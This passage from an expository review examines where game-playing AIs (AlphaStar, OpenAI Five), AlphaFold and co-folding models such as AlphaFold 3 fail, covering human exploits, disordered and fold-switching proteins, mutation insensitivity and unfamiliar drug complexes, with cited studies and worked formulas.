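StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018 Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, after beating his teammate Dario "TLO" Wünsch by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the matches and the training, which DeepMind designed partly to remove weaknesses that human players might exploit.

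Ordinary self-play can go in circles. A program learns to beat its current self, forgets how to handle an older strategy, and becomes vulnerable to it again. DeepMind's answer was a league of many agents:

1. DeepMind trained a first agent to imitate recorded human games. It beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time.
2. Copies of this agent entered the league, each with its own goal. One might try to beat a single rival, while another tried to beat many rivals using more of a particular unit.
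3. The agents played each other, and after each game reinforcement learning adjusted an agent's network toward its goal.
4. DeepMind regularly froze the existing agents and created new ones from them, with adjusted goals and opponents. The frozen agents stayed in the league, so new agents still had to be able to beat them.

An agent trained to beat one rival works like an adversarial policy, except that the rival can learn from its defeat. DeepMind later called such agents exploiters. Early in training, many agents relied on risky surprise attacks. Later agents learned to stop these attacks, which then largely disappeared from the league.

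After 14 days, DeepMind chose the mixture of agents that was hardest for any league member to exploit. If $A_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, and $p_i$ is the share of games given to agent $i$, this mixture is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i A_{ij}$$

The minimum covers only opponents in the league, so it excludes any strategy that no agent has discovered. A mixture can therefore look impossible to exploit and still lose to a person who uses such a strategy.

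MaNa won a rematch against AlphaStar in a live exhibition game in January 2019. His opponent was a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do, whereas the earlier agents had seen all visible units at once. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft fan site, credits the win to his careful scouting and an army well suited to beating AlphaStar's. A commenter under that report noticed that AlphaStar reacted exactly the same way each time MaNa threatened it with a flying transport.

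That reaction may have been a blind spot, but one game isn't enough to tell. The prototype had trained for only seven days, though DeepMind's internal ratings were almost the same for it as for the version that didn't need a camera. MaNa also knew much more about AlphaStar by then. Another commenter on the same page listed the camera, the transport, a weaker agent and a better-informed opponent as possible causes of the loss, and nobody replayed the game with one of them changed.

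AlphaStar later played on StarCraft II's public ladder, where by late 2019 it had reached Grandmaster level with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. This falls just short of superhuman in the strict sense of outperforming everyone.

### OpenAI Five and the public

Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero, and trained by self-play for ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

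OpenAI had reason to expect that the public would find ways to beat its Dota program. Its earlier program for one-on-one games had beaten several professionals, but Irpan (2019) recalls that when OpenAI let visitors at a tournament play it, they found many tricks that worked. OpenAI Five had also lost a game in August 2018 after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). That loss is weak evidence of brittleness, since bad heroes would handicap any team.

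A few days after the match against OG, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five for four days, in an event called the Arena. Irpan predicted that someone would find a simple trick to beat it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that 29 teams won a total of 42. So OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games, or about 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned.

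The first human win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Vice's *We Will Win* describes early winners who avoided fair fights, slowly built up resources, and attacked from several directions at once, which the program handled badly. They also exploited the few behaviors that programmers had written by hand. Players shared online what they learned, and the program couldn't adapt because OpenAI had switched off its learning.

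Vice's report dates from before any team had won twice in a row, so it doesn't explain the most interesting result. One team won ten games, almost a quarter of all the human wins. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes winning streaks of up to ten and says that teams repeated the patterns that had worked for them. Luck is a poor explanation. GamesBeat reports that the teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, and at that rate the probability of ten wins in a row is

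$$0.24^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one in 1.6 million. So this team had probably found something repeatable, but it may also have been an exceptionally good team. The players who beat the program were mostly from the game's top rank. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that no one had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the results support it, because a cheap trick shared online should have produced far more than 42 wins.

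OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch, which won more than 98% of its games against the old one. This shows that the new version was stronger, but it is little evidence about whether the methods human teams used to beat the old version would still have worked.

### How fair and how searching the contests were

| Contest | Limits on the game | Program's average reaction time | Human attempts | Human wins |
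|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's matches, 2018 | One race, one map, no camera | 350 milliseconds | 10 games by 2 professionals | 0 |
| AlphaStar's exhibition game, 2019 | Camera required | Not reported separately | 1 game | 1 |
| OpenAI Five's Arena, 2019 | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | 217 milliseconds | 7,257 games by 3,193 teams | 42 |

Reaction speed probably helped OpenAI Five a little, since people typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to what they see. AlphaStar reacted more slowly than that and averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional, but DeepMind later clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than theirs. The limits on heroes, races and maps also favored the programs by keeping the games close to what they had trained on and giving people fewer ways to try something unfamiliar.

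People are more likely to find a program's blind spots when they can play the same version many times. TLO and MaNa faced a different AlphaStar agent in each game, so a weakness they noticed in one game might be gone in the next. AlphaStar's 10–0 record is therefore good evidence of skill but weak evidence that it had no blind spots. The OpenAI Five Arena was a much better test because thousands of teams played against a frozen program. Chess engines get the most thorough test, because anyone can download a particular version and study it for years.

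But even the Arena lasted only four days, and all the opponents were human. OpenAI Five could have had a weakness like KataGo's that nobody found in that time.

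## AlphaFold on disordered, fold-switching and mutated proteins

AlphaFold's weaknesses become apparent when laboratory results disagree with its predictions. Many of the known disagreements involve proteins that have no fixed shape, more than one shape, or a sequence that someone has altered. AlphaFold's design and training data explain much of this.

### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Given a protein's sequence, AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for its evolutionary relatives and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. The alignment holds clues to the protein's shape. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often does harm unless the other changes too, so their columns tend to vary together. About 98% of such co-evolving pairs are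 close together in space, according to Lee and Porter (2026) in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the steps that follow:

1. A network called the Evoformer works on the alignment and on a second table, which has an entry for every pair of residues. In each of its 48 blocks, it uses the alignment to update the pairs and the pairs to update the alignment. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because two residues that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.
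2. Another network, the structure module, starts with every residue at the same point, then shifts and rotates the residues until they form a three-dimensional structure.
3. AlphaFold 2 feeds its results back in and repeats the process a few times, which the team calls recycling.
4. Five separately trained versions of the network each make a prediction, and the program picks the one with the highest confidence.

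AlphaFold 2 can also use templates, which are solved structures of related proteins.

AlphaFold 2 trained on solved structures released by the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of laboratory results. It also trained on structures that an early version had predicted for about 356,000 other sequences, and these predictions supplied three-quarters of the final version's training examples. Jumper and colleagues describe the goal of training as "the protein structure most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure". This goal doesn't include a protein's stability or any other shapes it can take.

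AlphaFold 2 does very well on ordinary new proteins. On 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in it, the median error in backbone position was 1.46 ångströms, about the width of a carbon atom. This figure excludes the worst-fitting 5% of each chain. But accuracy falls substantially when the alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold 2 takes as input contains fewer than about 30 sequences. Beyond about 100, extra sequences help only a little.

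AlphaFold also gives each residue a confidence score, called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. It is an estimate of another score, lDDT, which measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances around a residue. Suppose a residue has $n$ neighbors within a set radius in the true structure, and the prediction gets $n_\delta$ of those distances right to within $\delta$ ångströms. Then

$$\text{lDDT} = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{\delta\in\{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \frac{n_\delta}{n}$$

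*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that a small part of the network learns to predict pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, during training by comparing AlphaFold's output with laboratory structures. A pLDDT of 90 or more counts as very high, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and anything less as very low. *Fold or flop* stresses that the score reflects only local accuracy. Two halves of a protein can both have high scores even if AlphaFold has put them in the wrong position relative to each other.

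### Disordered regions

A typical folded protein has one shape with much lower energy than the rest, so it spends nearly all its time in that shape. An intrinsically disordered region has no such shape. *Fold-switching proteins* (Chakravarty and Porter, 2025) describes its energy landscape as broad, shallow basins among which the chain keeps moving. Any single structure therefore shows, at best, one of the many shapes the region takes. AlphaFold always outputs a structure, so the main sign that a region has no fixed shape is a low pLDDT.

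AlphaFold 2 usually gives disordered regions low confidence scores. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) report in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* that its predictions cover 99% of human protein sequences, but only 58% of the residues have high confidence. Many of the low-confidence stretches are disordered, and AlphaFold 2 often draws them as long, loose filaments. They also ran AlphaFold 2 on 99 proteins with known disordered regions. Confidence in those regions was systematically lower than in ordered proteins, even where the sequence had changed little over evolution. A low score doesn't prove disorder, though, since an ordered protein with few known relatives can also get one.

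AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also model DNA, drugs and other molecules bound to a protein. It generates structures differently from AlphaFold 2 and sometimes predicts order where there is none, such as a helix in a disordered region. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* calls these false structures "quite rare" and notes that their pLDDT is usually well below 50. But they may lack the ribbon-like look that made disorder easy to spot in AlphaFold 2's output, so a user who judges by shape alone could be misled.

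AlphaFold can also show a region as folded when it folds only with a partner. Jumper and colleagues count it as a strength that AlphaFold 2 predicts accurate structures for proteins that fold only around a haem group, an iron-containing molecule that isn't included in the program's input. These predictions are useful for studying the complete protein but wrong about the chain on its own.

### Proteins with two shapes

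Fold-switching proteins often change shape when they bind to something, and usually only part of the chain refolds. Experimenters have characterized nearly 100 of them, and by one estimate up to 4% of proteins in the PDB switch folds. KaiB, part of the daily clock in some bacteria, rearranges about 40 of its 108 residues. In RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control genes, one end changes from a bundle of helices to a sheet of strands.

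In a 2022 test, Chakravarty and Porter ran AlphaFold 2 on 98 fold-switching proteins. For the 93 with both shapes in the Protein Data Bank, they compared five predictions per protein with each shape. They report that 94% of the predictions captured one shape but not the other.

The 94% figure is the share of predictions that were closer to "Fold1" than to "Fold2". Chakravarty and Porter defined Fold1, with a few exceptions, as whichever shape at least three of the five predictions matched better, so predictions that favored either shape at random would score about 69%. A third of the predictions also resembled both shapes closely, often because the switching region is a small part of the protein. The figure does show that AlphaFold 2 nearly always settles on one shape, but it doesn't measure how many predictions were accurate. A more useful result is that AlphaFold 2 found both shapes for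 only 8 of the 93 proteins across four different settings.

AlphaFold's confidence score is a much weaker warning for fold-switching proteins than for disordered ones. It was moderate to high for 74% of the residues in switching regions. The predicted shape is often real, so a high score isn't necessarily a mistake, but a user has no reason to suspect that the protein has another shape.

Chakravarty and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2024, with more than 280,000 predictions for 92 fold switchers whose two shapes were probably both in AlphaFold 2's training set. They counted a method as successful on a protein if it produced both shapes of the switching region. AlphaFold 2 succeeded on 11 proteins at standard settings. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 7, even though the team supplied as many of the proteins' binding partners as it could. All methods together, including some designed to produce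 varied shapes, succeeded on 32 of the 92 proteins (35%).

The team then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins, each with a shape that AlphaFold had not trained on. AlphaFold succeeded on one, a much lower rate than 35%. But seven is a small sample, and five of the proteins are relatives of RfaH. If the true success rate were 35%, AlphaFold would still succeed on at most one of the seven about 24% of the time.

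Experiments on RfaH itself are better evidence of memorization. Chakravarty and colleagues gave ColabFold, a faster version of AlphaFold 2, only the sequence of RfaH's switching end, with no related sequences and no recycling. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices. In the laboratory, that end folds into a sheet on its own, and researchers have seen the helices only when the rest of the protein is attached. ColabFold seems to have matched the sequence to a structure from training, although that structure was wrong for the isolated piece. When the team supplied the whole protein and related sequences, ColabFold started with a sheet and drifted toward helices as it recycled. The alignments from each stage still produced a sheet when the team ran them from scratch, so the alignments weren't the source of the helices.

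But the sequence itself may favor helices. Lee and Porter report that CFold also predicts a bundle of helices from this sequence alone. CFold is a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without proteins' alternative shapes. According to Lee and Porter, its training set did not include the helical form of RfaH, so a network can apparently predict the helices without having memorized them.

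Other work supports the broader claim that the shape AlphaFold predicts depends on what is common in the PDB. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand induced domain motion* looks at enzymes that close around the molecule they bind. When open structures were more common in the PDB, 64.8% of AlphaFold 3's predictions without that molecule were closer to the open form. When closed structures were more common, 75.5% were closed, even though the molecule was absent. Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026), in *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, found that AlphaFold's choice between two folds sometimes reduces to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold rather than calculating which shape has less energy.

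### New folds and misleading relatives

AlphaFold can predict unfamiliar structures. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2 predicted a 2,180-residue chain with no structural relatives and packed its parts together correctly. A new fold seems harder to predict when the protein has a close relative that folds differently.

The human protein BCCIP comes in two versions whose sequences are 80% identical but whose folds are completely different. The beta version was probably in AlphaFold's training data, but the alpha version was not. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both gave the alpha version the beta version's shape, even when Chakravarty and colleagues included the partner bound to it in the laboratory structure. The alpha version may still have the beta shape when alone, which nobody had determined. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*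 gives a similar example, the inactive form of the immune protein interleukin-18, whose structure differs from the mature form's.

Such proteins look in-distribution because they have many relatives and their sequences are close to ones AlphaFold trained on. Most proteins with similar sequences have similar folds, but these are exceptions.

### AF-Cluster and the argument over why it works

AF-Cluster is a method for getting AlphaFold 2 to predict more than one shape for a protein. In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023) began with KaiB, a protein for which AlphaFold 2's prediction changed with the number of relatives it was given. With all of KaiB's relatives, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape that the protein takes less often. With just the 50 closest, it predicted the usual shape, and with the closest 100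 it went back to the rarer one. The team suspected that different relatives carried evidence for different shapes and that one set was masking the other. AF-Cluster therefore groups relatives with similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 separately on each group.

It found both shapes of KaiB, RfaH and a human protein called MAD2. It failed on three other proteins, which change shape when copies of them join together.

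AF-Cluster's most impressive results are the laboratory tests on KaiB. AF-Cluster predicted that a little-studied version of KaiB would mainly take the rarer shape. The team determined its structure by nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution, and it matched the prediction to within about 1.9 ångströms. They also used AlphaFold 2 to choose three mutations that should switch a different version of KaiB from its usual shape to the rarer one. The mutations raised the share of molecules in the rarer shape from 11% to 86%.

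Critics accept that AlphaFold 2 sometimes produces both shapes, but they dispute the explanation. Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, report that picking relatives at random works better than grouping them, and that AF-Cluster mistakes some single-shape relatives of KaiB for fold switchers. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* reports that, for versions of KaiB, leaving out the relatives altogether gave structures that were on average within 2 ångströms of AF-Cluster's. A single sequence contains no co-evolutionary information, so AlphaFold 2 must have been using something else.

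This check doesn't settle the matter. Wayment-Steele and colleagues had already tried it on the KaiB whose structure they determined, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the wrong shape when given no relatives. Lee and Porter recount a later reply in which Wayment-Steele and colleagues shuffled the columns of 12 groups of relatives to break the links between positions. AlphaFold 2 then predicted the correct shapes of RfaH and MAD2 less often. Lee and Porter responded by running CFold on the same 12 groups, and none of its 1,200 structures matched an experimental one. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 can predict a shape from such a group only if the shape was in its training data.

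Porter is a leading critic of AF-Cluster, and CFold may have failed partly because it is a weaker network. Still, the two sides' results are fairly consistent. Related sequences may help AlphaFold 2 select between shapes it learned in training, and both of KaiB's shapes were already known. AF-Cluster is therefore useful for studying a family like KaiB's, but its success there is weak evidence that it can discover an unknown second shape. Wayment-Steele and colleagues did propose one, for a tuberculosis protein called Mpt53, but it was still unconfirmed when they published.

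Newer models haven't solved the problem. CFold predicted 57% of alternative shapes correctly in Bryant and Noé's test, but mostly those that involve small or moderate movements. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* reports a test in which CFold generated at least 1,300 structures for each of eight fold switchers. CFold predicted only one alternative shape from outside its training set both accurately and confidently. Apple's SimpleFold, which doesn't use alignments, appeared to do well at predicting several shapes, but its tests scored whole proteins. When Lee and Porter looked more closely, they found it missed the alternative shapes of KaiB and MAD2, which methods based on AlphaFold can find.

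### Mutations

A single mutation can unfold a protein because folding is a close balance between large opposing forces. Let $\Delta G$ be the energy of the folded state minus that of the unfolded state, so that a more negative number means a more stable protein. If the protein is always in one state or the other, the unfolded share is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta G/RT}}$$

where $RT$ is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. For most compact proteins, $\Delta G$ is between −15 and −5. At −5, only about 0.02% of the molecules are unfolded. Now suppose that a mutation puts a charged residue in the protein's oily core, at a cost of 6 kilocalories per mole. $\Delta G$ becomes +1, and about 84% of the molecules are unfolded.

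For AlphaFold, the same mutation changes one entry in one row of the alignment, and the related sequences in the other rows still indicate the original fold. The training data also contain few counterexamples, because a protein that doesn't fold rarely yields a structure for the PDB.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested how far this insensitivity goes. They replaced 5% to 70% of the residues in each of 200 single-chain and multi-chain proteins. They chose damaging replacements, such as a large water-loving residue in place of a small oily one, and concentrated them near the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to be in the protein's core. They compared AlphaFold 3's new predictions with its original ones using the TM-score, which measures overall similarity from 0 to 1. A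 score of 0.5 or more means roughly the same fold.

With 40% of residues replaced, AlphaFold still predicted the same fold on average for single-chain proteins, and did so for more than 40% of multi-chain proteins. Most single-chain proteins also kept their predicted fold when 10% of residues were deleted. Predicted contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half differed from the original prediction once 20% of residues had changed.

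AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as more residues were replaced. Its overall ranking score averaged 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. Users commonly treat anything above 0.6 as high confidence, and the score dropped below that only with 40% replaced.

The predictions of ESMFold, which predicts structure from a single sequence without an alignment, changed sharply between 20% and 40% replacement, while AlphaFold 3's didn't collapse until 70%. That fits the idea that the related sequences in the alignment keep AlphaFold's prediction from changing, but the two programs also differ in other ways. ESMFold's greater sensitivity doesn't make it more accurate, because if the mutated protein would really unfold, a different folded structure is just as wrong as the original one.

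Feldman and colleagues compared predictions only with other predictions, so their results measure how much the replacements change AlphaFold 3's predictions but can't show how often those predictions are wrong. Natural relatives often keep the same fold even when far more than 40% of their residues differ. The argument that AlphaFold 3 is wrong therefore depends on these replacements being especially damaging, which is plausible but would need laboratory tests to confirm. Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold relies on memorized templates, but they found no clear difference between proteins with and without relatives in the training set, which is hard to explain if each prediction comes from one memorized structure.

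AlphaFold's defenders can reply that asking it whether a mutation unfolds a protein is a misuse, because it was built to predict the folds of natural proteins, not their stability. Its training goal supports them. A program trained to predict the likeliest PDB structure will reasonably return the folded form, since that is the form the protein would have if it were in the PDB at all.

I'd be wrong to leave fold switchers out of that reply, since some mutations move a protein from one real fold to another.

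The reply is weaker for fold-switching and mutated proteins, because they do have folded structures to predict. Feldman and colleagues mutated 15 fold switchers in the regions that experiments had linked to switching, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold until they had replaced 40% of the residues. Wayment-Steele and colleagues tested 12 engineered variants of two small protein domains, in which a few mutations can change one fold into the other. AlphaFold 2 at its standard settings picked the right fold for 8 of the 12 and AF-Cluster for 10, where guessing would get about 6.

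Even when a mutation does change AlphaFold's prediction, the change may be unrelated to the mutation's biological effect. In *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations*, Lokau, Ramón Roth and colleagues (2026) modeled 15 mutations of an immune receptor that are linked to a skull disorder. Some of them stop the receptor from reaching the cell surface, most likely because it misfolds. Yet AlphaFold 3's models of all 15 mutants matched the normal receptor's laboratory structure more closely than its model of the normal receptor did. Seven variants from a general population database had the same effect. The team traced this to AlphaFold 3's template selection, which excluded the best-fitting template for the normal sequence but included it once a single residue had changed.

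A deliberate search can also find small sequence changes that greatly alter the predicted structure. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) describes a search that changes at most three residues and sometimes misleads AlphaFold 2 badly. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) applies a similar attack to 111 proteins related to COVID-19. Changing five residues produced very different predicted structures, with about the same confidence as before. Such attacks rely on the assumption that so few changes should not alter a protein's real shape. That is usually true, but three mutations were enough to switch KaiB from one fold to another.

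These weaknesses matter most in protein design. Several design programs repeatedly adjust a sequence until AlphaFold predicts the target structure, which takes the sequence far from natural ones. If AlphaFold's predictions barely change in response to damaging mutations, these programs can produce a sequence that AlphaFold predicts will fold well but that doesn't fold in the laboratory.

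## AlphaFold 3 and similar models on unfamiliar drug complexes

Most drugs are small molecules that act by binding to a protein. Chemists use the structure of a candidate drug bound to its target to decide which parts of the drug to change, so a wrong structure can waste a lot of time and money. AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs predict these structures. On average they beat earlier methods by a wide margin, but they do much worse when the drug and protein fit together in a way unlike those in their training data.

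### Predicting the protein and the drug together

A ligand is a small molecule that binds to a protein, usually in a pocket, and its pose is its exact position and shape there. Older programs find poses by docking. They start from a known structure of the protein, try the ligand in many positions, and score each one with a simplified model of the physics. A co-folding model predicts the structure of the protein and ligand together from only the protein's sequence and a chemical description of the ligand. Walters traces the approach to Charm Therapeutics' DragonFold project in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*.

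*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) describes the design that AlphaFold 3 and its successors share. As in AlphaFold 2, a large network first builds a table of pairs, which now also covers the ligand's atoms. A smaller network then uses the table to repeatedly adjust random atom positions until they form a structure. Different random starts give different structures, so researchers often generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence score.

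To check a pose, researchers line up the predicted and laboratory binding sites and measure how far the ligand's atoms are from where they should be. If atom $i$ of $N$ is at $x_i$ in the prediction and $y_i$ in the laboratory structure, the error is

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i - y_i\rVert^2}$$

By convention, a pose is correct if its RMSD is under 2 ångströms. That is enough for docking, which takes the protein's structure as given, but a co-folding model can also get the protein wrong. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore also scores the contacts between ligand and protein. It applies the lDDT score, which runs from 0 to 1, to the distances between them and requires more than 0.8. About 8% of the predictions examined had a small enough RMSD but failed on contacts. One had an RMSD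 of only 1.63 ångströms but a contact score of 0.43.

The scores that made co-folding famous use the 2-ångström rule alone. On PoseBusters, a standard set of test complexes, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly without information about where they bind. The best earlier result was 38%, from the AI docking program DiffDock. With the binding site given, AlphaFold 3 reached 93%, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a physics-based docking program.

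### Rewriting the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran the binding-site tests in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* to see whether co-folding models get these results by modelling how the atoms interact. They altered ligands as well as proteins.

Their main example is CDK2, a human enzyme, bound to ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many processes in cells. ATP has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, which positively charged residues in the pocket hold in place. The team replaced all 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of ATP, and did so in three ways:

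- **Glycine** has almost no side chain, so these replacements remove most of the contacts that hold ATP.
- **Phenylalanine** has a bulky, oily ring. Eleven of these rings should fill the pocket and leave no room for ATP.
- **Dissimilar residues** differ as much as possible from the originals in size and polarity. For example, positively charged lysine became glycine, and small alanine became tryptophan, which is very large.

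The team ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on each version. They also used physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in the pocket.

| CDK2's binding site | Where the four models put ATP | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | In the pocket, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms | 61% |
| Glycine | In the pocket, in much the same pose | 42% |
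| Phenylalanine | Entirely in the pocket for two models, still biased toward it for the others | 0% |
| Dissimilar residues | In the pocket, in much the same pose | 0% |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and has a clear path into the pocket, so it may well bind some of the time. The other two results are stronger evidence, because several of the predictions have overlapping atoms, which is impossible whether or not ATP binds.

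The models responded inconsistently to changes in the ligand. When the team replaced ATP's phosphates with a positively charged group, all four models left the molecule roughly where it was. With three such groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two barely moved it. In the simulations, the altered molecule was unbound in every case. In another test, the team added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to weaken its hold on an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after a single methyl group, although in the simulations glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time.

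CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the mutations on the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a complex that was not in that data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again predicted nearly the same pose for every version of the protein.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a common test set for docking. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the laboratory pose when the protein was unchanged. After the mutations, it still placed 42% to 52% within that distance, depending on the type of replacement. The mutations clearly affect AlphaFold 3's predictions, but it often keeps the old pose with high confidence after they remove the contacts that supported it.

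Masters and colleagues suspect that the unchanged alignment and templates are responsible, as they may be for mutated proteins without ligands. They found no link between a prediction's sensitivity to mutations and the number of examples in the training set, which is some evidence against the idea that the model simply copies one memorized complex.

The models can't indicate that a ligand doesn't bind, so they have to place it somewhere. Because they were trained on structures in which ligands do bind, the usual pocket is a reasonable guess. This explains why they leave ATP near its pocket, but it doesn't justify overlapping atoms. The mutated sites are also artificial, so measuring how often co-folding misleads chemists requires tests on natural proteins.

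### Success falls with similarity to the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues built a test called Runs N' Poses and used it to compare AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that the Protein Data Bank released between the end of September 2021, when the four models' training data ends, and January 2025.

A recent complex isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one, because laboratories often publish structures that closely resemble older ones. The team therefore compared each test complex with the training complexes, using

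$$s = 100 \times \max_t\,\big[\,o_t \times c_t\,\big]$$

where $t$ runs over the training complexes. The overlap $o_t$ measures how well the two ligands' poses match in volume and in the placement of chemical features. The coverage $c_t$ is the share of residues around the test ligand that line up with residues around the training ligand. Both run from 0 to 1. If the ligands overlap by 0.9 but only 20% of the pocket lines up, that training complex scores 18. If the whole pocket lines up but the ligands overlap by only 0.45, it scores 45. The MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues used has a score of about 46, so it was new to the models but not extremely unusual.

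All four models did worse as similarity fell, and Walters describes the decline as almost linear. By his reading, once similarity drops below 80, the models fall noticeably short of the 80–90% success rates in most co-folding papers. *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports that in a test by Isomorphic Labs, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 23.3% of the least similar complexes, those with scores of 20 or less. Jang and colleagues got 28.9% when they ran AlphaFold 3 on the benchmark's low-similarity subset.

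A few heavily studied proteins don't explain the decline. One group of similar complexes contains 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme, but the decline remained with only one complex from each group. It also remained when the 2-ångström rule was the only test of success. The problem is hard to see in PoseBusters because 87% of its complexes have a similarity above 50.

The models' successes at low similarity were mainly with molecules that had more than 100 close analogs in the training data, bound in many different pockets, such as relatives of amino acids and nucleotides. Most drug-like molecules appear in few structures, so a shortage of data probably explains part of the decline.

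### The right pocket but the wrong pose

The models usually found the right pocket in Runs N' Poses, even when they got the pose wrong. They also predicted the pocket's overall shape well. AlphaFold 3's score for the relative positions of the pocket's residues was above 0.8 in 92% of cases, and the other three models did about as well. Even at similarity scores of 30 to 40, the test protein shared an average of more than 60% of its sequence with the closest training complex. Most of these failures therefore involve a new pose in a familiar pocket.

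Choosing better among the 25 predictions would help a little. But when Škrinjar and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the most accurate of the 25, the success rate was still lower for complexes less similar to the training data. For many unfamiliar complexes, none of the 25 predictions had the right pose.

Small changes to a familiar ligand can also cause errors. In one example, all four models built part of the molecule as its mirror image, although the input specified the correct form. The team suggests that the models were imitating a similar group in the closest training complex.

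Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether more training data would help by comparing Boltz-1 with Boltz-2. Boltz-2's training data runs to June 2023, 20 months later than Boltz-1's, and includes more than 25,000 additional entries from the Protein Data Bank. They ran both models on complexes released after that date and measured similarity separately against each model's own training data. The extra data moved more of the test complexes into the high-similarity groups, where success is common. But at any given low level of similarity, Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1. Few very dissimilar complexes were left to test, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

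How much this matters depends on how unusual a typical drug project is. Walters reports that developers of co-folding models tend to think most projects resemble known complexes, while many drug researchers think most effort goes into new targets. He suspects the truth is in between. Three-quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, but the benchmark samples published structures, which may be more familiar than the complexes companies are working on. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested co-folding on one target in a more realistic setting.

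### Whether docking does any better

Docking, like co-folding, often fails. Škrinjar and colleagues compared AlphaFold 3 with several methods based on docking or on copying a known structure, and counted the best of 25 poses for each.

When they docked each ligand back into its own laboratory structure, success was about the same at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder. But this test gives the docking program a pocket already shaped to fit the ligand, and nobody has such a structure before solving the complex. When the team instead used AlphaFold 3's predicted protein and docked the ligand where AlphaFold 3 had put it, success again fell as similarity fell. On familiar complexes, this method did worse than AlphaFold 3 alone.

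They also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it to fit. On familiar complexes, this did almost as well as AlphaFold 3. The method can't be used in practice, because the team needed the correct answer to choose which complex to copy. But its success suggests that a model could do well on familiar complexes mostly by reproducing known poses.

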